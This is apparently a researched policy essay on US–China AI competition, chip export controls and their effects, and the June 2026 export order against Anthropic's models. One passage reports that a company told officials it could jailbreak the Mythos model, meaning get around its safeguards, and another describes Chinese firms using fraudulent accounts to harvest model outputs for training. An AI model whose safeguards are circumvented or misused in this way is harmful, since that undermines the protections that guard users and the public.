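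Matheny later became chief executive of RAND, which also received money from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls," according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, although Matheny had a reason to advertise RAND's work. He was presumably referring to the revised controls issued that month, not the original ones.

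The evidence that the Horizon fellowships influenced policy is weaker. Horizon trains people with technical skills and places them in government offices and think tanks, and Open Philanthropy was its first funder. In October 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized a Politico investigation that found more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Some worked in the Defense and State Departments and for congressional committees that handle AI. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Open Philanthropy told Politico that it played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. The fellowships gave the funder's allies a presence in Washington, but officials who have described the origins of the 2022 controls credit White House staff, not Horizon fellows.

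### The charge in *Jacobin*

In February 2024, the American socialist magazine Jacobin published the best-known attack on this network, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*. The article accuses effective altruist think tanks of using their access to the White House to promote a hawkish agenda and to present AI as a new arms race. It says the 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its main evidence is that senior officials had earlier written and spoken for CSET in favor of such controls.

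That evidence shows where the officials got their ideas, but not that CSET directed them once they were in office. Jacobin's claim about tension has better support. Chivvis and Hsia report that NSC officials knew the controls would harm relations with China and decided that slowing its technological progress was worth that harm. China later restricted American access to critical minerals and rare earths.

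CSET's defenders reply that it also worked to calm fears about Chinese AI. Under Matheny, it published research suggesting that China was less advanced than much of Washington believed, and one of its researchers, Helen Toner, has often argued against hawkish assumptions. Some of the people involved thought that exaggerated fears would feed an arms race. This is a good answer to the claim that CSET exaggerated the threat, but a weaker one on the controls, because a researcher who believed that China was behind could still want to keep it there. CSET's research also found that China would struggle to build its own chipmaking machines, and supporters of the controls used that finding to argue that the controls would work.

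Effective altruists disagreed about export controls. Some saw an advantage in slowing China without directly speeding up American AI. Others replied that the controls are a declaration of hostility and that nobody who wanted to avoid a race would choose them. The EA Forum's *Export controls* page lists a post in which Stephen Clare asked how the new restrictions would affect existential risk. If effective altruists had planned the policy together, they would presumably have already answered that question.

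Zilan Qian has argued that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety" because the label makes it harder to work with Chinese counterparts on safety. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, accepts that Americans often explain the controls badly but argues that the controls are part of AI safety.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of what AI safety workers think about China or export controls. The closest is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. In October and November 2022, just after the controls appeared, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of the field which policy goals they favored, and 107 replied. It shared the results separately, with conditions on how readers may pass them on, and its public announcement gives no figures on China. Some effective altruists suspect that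 their colleagues in Washington are more hawkish than the rest of the movement, because people there lose influence if they seem relaxed about China. That is plausible, but it is a guess without survey data.

### How companies used the race

Technology companies, as well as AI safety advocates, told Washington about a race with China. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the companies used this story between 2017 and 2025. Liu's companion article in Transformer sets out the argument, using newspaper advertisements, industry papers, testimony to Congress and interviews to match what companies said about China with what they wanted from the government at the time.

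Hashim and Liu have a connection to one side of this history. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses. Coefficient Giving also supports the journalism center where Liu works. The article names Open Philanthropy, CSET and RAND among the groups that shaped Biden's approach, but it covers the companies at greater length.

The idea of an AI race with China took hold in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used it to argue against restrictions and for public funding. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official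 later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Defense contractors wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells AI software to militaries, said either America or its adversaries would own the technology. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

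Other companies cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful AI models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on President Trump's AI plan and asked for faster construction of data centers and looser copyright rules.

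This method shows that the race story was useful to the companies that told it. Liu accepts that it cannot show the companies disbelieved the story. It also cannot show that the story caused the spending and policies that followed, since the Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway.

One way to distinguish safety-minded hawks from commercial ones is by the rules they want for American developers. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and also wants binding rules for companies like his own, while Andreessen Horowitz used China as a reason to reject such rules. This test is imperfect because Anthropic also benefits if Chinese competitors lack chips. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls Anthropic's position incoherent because international safety rules would need cooperation from China, the country Anthropic wants to deny chips. Triolo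 points out that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes."

Some people belong to both groups. In January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." The same year, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejects a bid for an American monopoly.

### The race as a reason to sell chips

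Nvidia, which makes most of the chips at issue, draws the opposite conclusion and says America wins the race by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who was Trump's top AI official, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Biden's Treasury had made much the same argument without success.

Sacks's version also depends on what counts as winning. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, selling a rival the chips to build it looks reckless. But several Trump officials doubt that AGI is near. They define winning as having the world use American chips and software, so they think every sale helps. Nvidia also has a financial interest in selling to China, whose share of its revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024.

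In August 2025, the administration reversed its ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 with conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. By then, the NSC had lost much of its technical staff. A former official compared the result to trying to build "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." The network that promoted the controls had influence mainly because its members held key jobs, and after they left, Nvidia's chief executive could take his case directly to the president.

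## Are the United States and China in fact racing?

Whether the United States and China are racing depends on the goal. In military AI, they are building up against each other. In commercial AI, they compete hard, but there is no point at which one of them wins. The evidence for a race to AGI is much weaker, because China's government does not seem to be trying to build it first, although some Chinese companies would like to.

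Many developers are building AI very fast, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that this does not mean speed best serves their own interests. Leaders who say they must win use that claim to excuse risks to other people and to explain why they need not ask their rivals to slow down. Both arguments fail if the leaders would lose little by slowing down.

| Contest | What would show a race | What would count against one |
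|---|---|---|
| AGI | Both governments aim to be first, concentrate chips and money on it, and accept danger for speed | One government treats AGI as a distant or optional goal and spends its money elsewhere |
| Commercial adoption | Each tries to take markets and set standards before the other can | Each mainly wants benefits at home that do not depend on the other falling behind |
| Military AI | Each buys weapons and sets deadlines in response to the other | Each is arming mainly for other wars |

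### AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," which Rendall and colleagues quote with approval. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, that China's leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wrote that the race to AGI is among American companies.

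Chinese policy documents mostly suggest that AGI is not the government's main goal. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that many countries can profit from at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes a meeting in Tokyo where a Chinese expert said that some people in China were interested in AGI but that the idea did not drive Party policy or investment.

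A government could leave a secret priority out of its published plans, but computing power is harder to hide. A state project to build AGI would probably have to pool the country's chips, and Transformer finds no concerted effort by Beijing to do so.

American companies also outspend Chinese ones. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. China has large sums available too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for the AI industry, though that money won't necessarily go toward developing AGI.

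Even if China badly wanted AGI, it would make little sense for its labs to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. The spending gap is therefore weaker evidence of China's intentions than what it does when it can get more chips. A country racing to AGI would presumably buy every chip it could. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip it is allowed to buy, while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Bessent was defending his government's chip policy, but if he is right about the orders, China is giving up computing power now in the hope of independence later.

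The contrary evidence comes mostly from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese developers also lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) finds that open models have consistently come close to the best closed ones within months. Späth, whose analysis for an Austrian institute was produced with the country's defense ministry, concludes that the contest is winner-take-all for the United States and China. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers.

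Chinese companies are close behind partly because they copy American models. Anthropic has documented three of them using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and training their own models on the answers. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI.

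None of this shows that Beijing is trying to be first. A developer that trains on the outputs of a competitor's model is following that competitor, and may be content to do so. But American hawks fairly reply that intentions can change quickly. If China's leaders decided tomorrow that AGI would settle the balance of power, they would start only months behind.

The United States might not widen that gap by going faster. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a leader who speeds up often helps the follower speed up too. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades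 because building them takes factories and practical skill that rivals can't get from a published paper.

### Commercial adoption

If the goal is to put AI to use, China is plainly trying hard. It deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and it has 18 fully automated port terminals with another 27 under construction, according to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. These figures measure AI use only loosely, since a robot arm that repeats one weld may not use any AI, but they fit the priorities of the AI+ Initiative.

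The American government wants adoption too, but it emphasizes dominance more. The first line of its 2025 AI Action Plan says the country is in a race for "global dominance," and the plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

Countries can take standards and export markets from each other, but most of the benefits of adopting AI do not come at another country's expense. A faster port in Shanghai does not harm the port of Los Angeles and may even help it. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that an early lead in AI products would last, because customers switch easily between models and care about price as well as intelligence. They compare AI to any other competitive industry, where a lead is worth having but does not justify dropping the usual safety rules.

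### Military AI

The same authors object that a race needs a finish line, like the Moon landing, and that AI has none. This is a good objection to talk of "winning" AI, but not to talk of an arms race, which can go on indefinitely. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2021), a US Air Force research center, called the technological contest with China a race "without end."

The American programs are better documented. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years for about $1 billion. Officials said it was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered the military to build AI into various systems. He said that military AI is a race in which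 "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

American forces already use AI to find targets on a large scale. Späth writes that the Maven Smart System, which combines Palantir's software with Anthropic's Claude, helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. The campaign struck 13,000 targets over 38 days. In an earlier test, 20 people using Maven matched the work of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war.

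China publishes much less. In its 2019 defense white paper, it said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon and accused the United States of provoking military competition. In 2020 a state-owned electronics group showed a truck that launched a swarm of small attack drones, and in September 2025 the army paraded uncrewed combat aircraft through Beijing. Governments choose what to display at such events, which may not be what their units can use. CSET researchers estimated in 2021, from public purchase records, that China's military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about twice what the Pentagon requested for AI in 2021, but the two totals cover different things, and secret spending could change either.

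The United States and China each cite the other's forces as a reason for building their own, so the label "arms race" fits, but their rivalry does not explain all of their military use of AI. The war in Ukraine would have pushed both militaries toward drones that can finish an attack alone, because jamming there cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. The United States also used Maven, its military's AI targeting system, against Iran, not China.

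The military contest may also have little to do with the one over AGI. In the Cairo Review, Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no links to its armed forces. Even if that is true, an army could still use their open-weight models, which anyone can download. But a small attack drone does not need a frontier model to recognize a tank, so the two governments could stop competing over AGI and still keep stockpiling drones.

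### How a false belief could come true

If Washington mistakenly believes that China is racing to AGI, it could set off a security dilemma. The United States would spend more and restrict China, and Chinese leaders would see this as preparation for domination and respond with a crash program of their own. Washington would then have evidence for its belief. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition," meaning one that comes true because people act on it.

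Whether this can happen depends on what each side stands to gain. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, racing alone earns 4 points and mutual restraint only 3, so each government would race from the start, even if it fully trusted the other to hold back.

Now change one number. Say that racing alone is worth only 2.5, because a hasty project might end in disaster and there was no rival to fear. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then:

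- holding back is worth 3*p*, because it earns nothing if the rival races;
- racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*, because a mutual race still earns 2.

Holding back is better when *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, is above 0.8. A government that is 90 percent sure of its rival's restraint expects 2.7 points from holding back and 2.45 from racing, so it holds back. If alarming speeches and newspaper advertisements cut its confidence to 70 percent, the figures become 2.1 and 2.35, and it races even though the technology hasn't changed. The rival notices and races too.

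If the race was real from the start, China should have been pursuing AGI before Americans began to talk and act as if it were, and American restraint should make no difference. If Americans' belief in a race created it, China's effort should have begun later, and credible American restraint should slow it.

The record on timing is mixed. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and adopted its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, so its wish for technological independence predates the American chip controls. But neither policy was a bid for AGI, and any Chinese rush to AGI would follow years of American warnings about one. There are some early signs of the feedback. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. At a Shanghai conference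 in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American Action Plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

Restraint has barely been tested. The United States relaxed its chip controls and China kept building its own chips, but China had good reason to expect another reversal. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power.

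### The 2026 talks

The two governments began official talks on AI in 2026. Their negotiators discussed it the weekend before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the Chinese side described the wider trade consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which is to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is little evidence of Chinese ambitions, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

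Bessent said in November that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump spoke against global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The dispute over chips was still unresolved.

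These steps are useful, but rivals can take them without slowing down. The United States and the Soviet Union installed a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Xi's language also doesn't show that Beijing has stopped competing. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders still see the rivalry as permanent and are using the calm to gain time.

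After Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the countries would not affect this. That goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A drone swarm that selected its own targets would satisfy that rule if a person had ordered the attack.

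## How do chip export controls work, and what have they done?

The chips that Trump and Xi still disagreed about in Shenzhen come from a supply chain with very few companies at each step. An export control cuts a buyer off at one of those steps. The American controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have bought. But some restricted goods have reached China anyway, and the controls have changed direction several times and given China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

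### Why chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few other American companies, including AMD and Google, design most of the rest. They rely on TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers to print the finest patterns on silicon. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese chipmakers use an older type of machine with 193-nanometer light. They can still make small features by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

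An Nvidia chip can travel from Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. The US government still claims authority over the chip because TSMC makes it with American software and equipment. The government first used this type of rule against Huawei.

Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to enforce than controls on chips. A lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by its maker. A chip fits in a suitcase, and a company can use one over the internet without possessing it.

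### The performance formula

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It requires a license to export chips above certain limits and sets a policy for judging applications. It refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", while exporters have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

The main limit is on *total processing performance*, or TPP:

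TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same score for both. The regulation counts "multiply-accumulate" steps and doubles them, but data sheets already count each step as two operations, so their figures don't need doubling. The score must use the "dense" figure. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the values in a calculation are zero.

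| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Chip area (square millimeters) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times that, and the H20 less than half. Since 2023, lower thresholds have also applied to chips above certain densities. The threshold is 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these rules, and its TPP falls 32 points short of the first threshold, while its density is 0.3 too low for the second to apply.

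The formula also ignores memory. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, but a chip running a model for users often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. A Chinese company with H20s is therefore at a large disadvantage in training new models and a smaller one in running them.

### Four years of changes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
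| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of chips that score at least 4,800 and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It restricts chipmaking tools too. |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS drops the data-exchange test and adds performance density. From November, the rule also covers foreign units of Chinese companies. |
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. |
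| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for the H20. |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule. |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to allow H20 sales again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the H200. |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review. |
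| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. |

The first rule had a gap that let Nvidia sell China the H800. This chip did arithmetic as fast as an H100, but it stayed legal for a year because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

The Diffusion Rule tried to close another gap in the controls, access to chips through third countries. It set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, added controls on the weights of closed AI models. Exporters had until May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that month after protests from industry and American allies.

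The H200 decision was a larger reversal than the one on the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more memory, so it scores more than three times the threshold. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, lists the conditions for a license: the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, a third party in the United States must test the chips, and the seller must check who will use them, including any remote users.

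### The rules in December 2026

Chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rules by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. Some exporters seem to have thought these sales no longer needed a license once the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) told them to keep applying for licenses, because the requirement was older than that rule. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that the location of the buyer's parent company matters as well as the delivery address.

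Until November, a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the new rule limits this. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license.

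That limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP. Renting a cluster of that size would now require a license. Clusters below the limit would not need one, and a company might rent several from unconnected operators, although training one large model across them would be awkward.

The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the Commerce Secretary judged that chips sent to these countries were unusually likely to end up elsewhere. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

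### What Congress wants to add

Three bills would make parts of this system law, and harder for a president to reverse. None had passed by 4 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, backed them on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

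- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls.

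Tracking could work by "pinging", in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. It has since said that it will require many cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

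The Chip Security Act might not lead to tracking, because the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a data center expecting inspectors can move chips before they arrive. The version of the bill that Rehman read, which a House committee passed in March, also gave the department up to a year to impose any requirement.

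### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic had argued for export controls for years before BIS used them against the company. On 12 June 2026, BIS ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

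The order covered people inside the country because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so it would have shut many of Anthropic's engineers out of the company's own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, though some of those people are American citizens.

BIS's reasons for acting are still disputed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that another company had told officials it could "jailbreak" Mythos (get around its safeguards). Anthropic called this a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models behaved the same way. A later report said officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report relied on one source, and Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

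Anthropic's defense resembles the case for selling chips to China, which is that a control loses the seller business and denies a rival little if the rival can get much the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic can consistently accept this argument for models and reject it for chips, because the argument depends on how good the substitute is, and Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's. Hoefer also gives the opposing argument that a government may not want to wait for proof that a dangerous capability is new, because nobody can take it back once it has spread.

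The larger difference between the two controls is procedural. A chip designer can work out from a published formula whether a product needs a license, as Nvidia did with the H20. Anthropic got a letter that the government has not made public, and there was no published standard for which test results would lead to which restriction. Shortly before the order, Amodei had endorsed mandatory testing with government power to block unsafe releases, which would allow the same outcome through a process that companies could see in advance.

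By 1 July the department had reversed its ban on Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the damage lasted, because foreign customers had learned that they could lose access to American AI overnight. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai cannot have built a model in a day, so the release is evidence of good marketing more than of a change in what Chinese companies develop. But customers' fear of losing access is a real harm, and it would grow if such orders became common. The November rule deleted the Diffusion Rule's classification for AI model weights, ending BIS's earlier attempt to control models through a published rule.

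### Measured effects

The available figures come from different years and vary in quality.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese operators had become more secretive. The gap is consistent with the controls having worked, but American companies were also spending far more, so some gap would exist without the controls.

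**Smuggling.** Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from press reports, court cases and sellers' claims. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged it. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies, with some of the chips possibly going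 to China. Huang says Nvidia obeyed the rules.

**Stockpiling.** Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in roughly the ten weeks before the April 2025 license requirement. Some of that was probably hoarding, and some was demand from companies that wanted to run DeepSeek's popular new models. Chinese chip factories also bought chipmaking machines early. China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 49 percent in the first half of 2024, although ASML said this was partly because it was filling old orders. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to Faisal.

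In June 2025 an American official told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, which suggests that the official's figure was too low. Some of this output relied on foreign silicon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Huawei had used front companies to get more than two million pieces of processor silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough for about a million of its leading chips.

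### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls spurred China's AI development. They write that after three years of tightening, the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed, and Chinese developers had learned to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, Chinese open models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 to create demand for Chinese chips.

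The OpenRouter figure is weak evidence about capability because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often choose a cheap one that is good enough. China also had to manage without good chips for less than those three years, since it could legally buy the H800 until October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the model's success in late 2024 is weak evidence about the effect of the tighter rule.

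People in China who wanted the chips have said the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them efficiently, but an efficient developer would usually do better still with more chips. American companies can also copy the methods that Chinese developers publish.

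The argument that the controls spurred Chinese progress is stronger for chips than for models. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but its best AI companies preferred Nvidia, and Huawei struggled to win them as customers. The controls helped Huawei win them. They also made Nvidia's H200 seem risky to buy, since Washington could stop the supply again.

The controls probably reduce the computing power that China has now and increase what it may be able to make later. How soon it can do so depends mostly on its access to chipmaking machines. Chinese companies can design good chips, but without ASML's best equipment they struggle to make them in large numbers. For that reason, the MATCH Act may matter more than a new ban on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia already cannot sell to China. An early version of the act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted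 machines in China. After negotiations, they would only need American permission.

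## Are chip export controls a kind of arms control?

Chip export controls and arms control can both leave a government with less military power than it wanted. But China never agreed to the chip controls, the United States accepts no matching limit, and Washington can tighten or drop the controls whenever it likes. That makes them a form of technology denial, in which a state blocks a rival's access to a technology without the rival's consent and without limiting itself.

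Denying a technology to some states can become part of an agreement if those states get something in return, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The United States has not offered China a comparable bargain over AI chips, though some supporters of the controls hope it will.

### How denial differs from a treaty

Fujimoto and Benz trace arms control to the idea that enemies can both gain from a limit. Each side gives something up because the other does. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Denial involves no such exchange, and the NPT falls between denial and arms control.

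| | Chip export controls | NPT | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the restricted state consent? | No | Yes, by joining | Yes |
| Does the state that wants the limit accept one too? | No, though its companies lose sales | Five nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament | Yes, the same one |
| What does the rule restrict? | Chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power, whatever their use | Nuclear weapons, but not peaceful nuclear technology | One class of missile |
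| Who checks? | American officials and exporters, who investigate buyers | International inspectors, who visit nuclear sites | Each side, on the other's territory |
| What ends it? | A decision in Washington | Nothing, but a member can leave on three months' notice | Withdrawal on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2019 |

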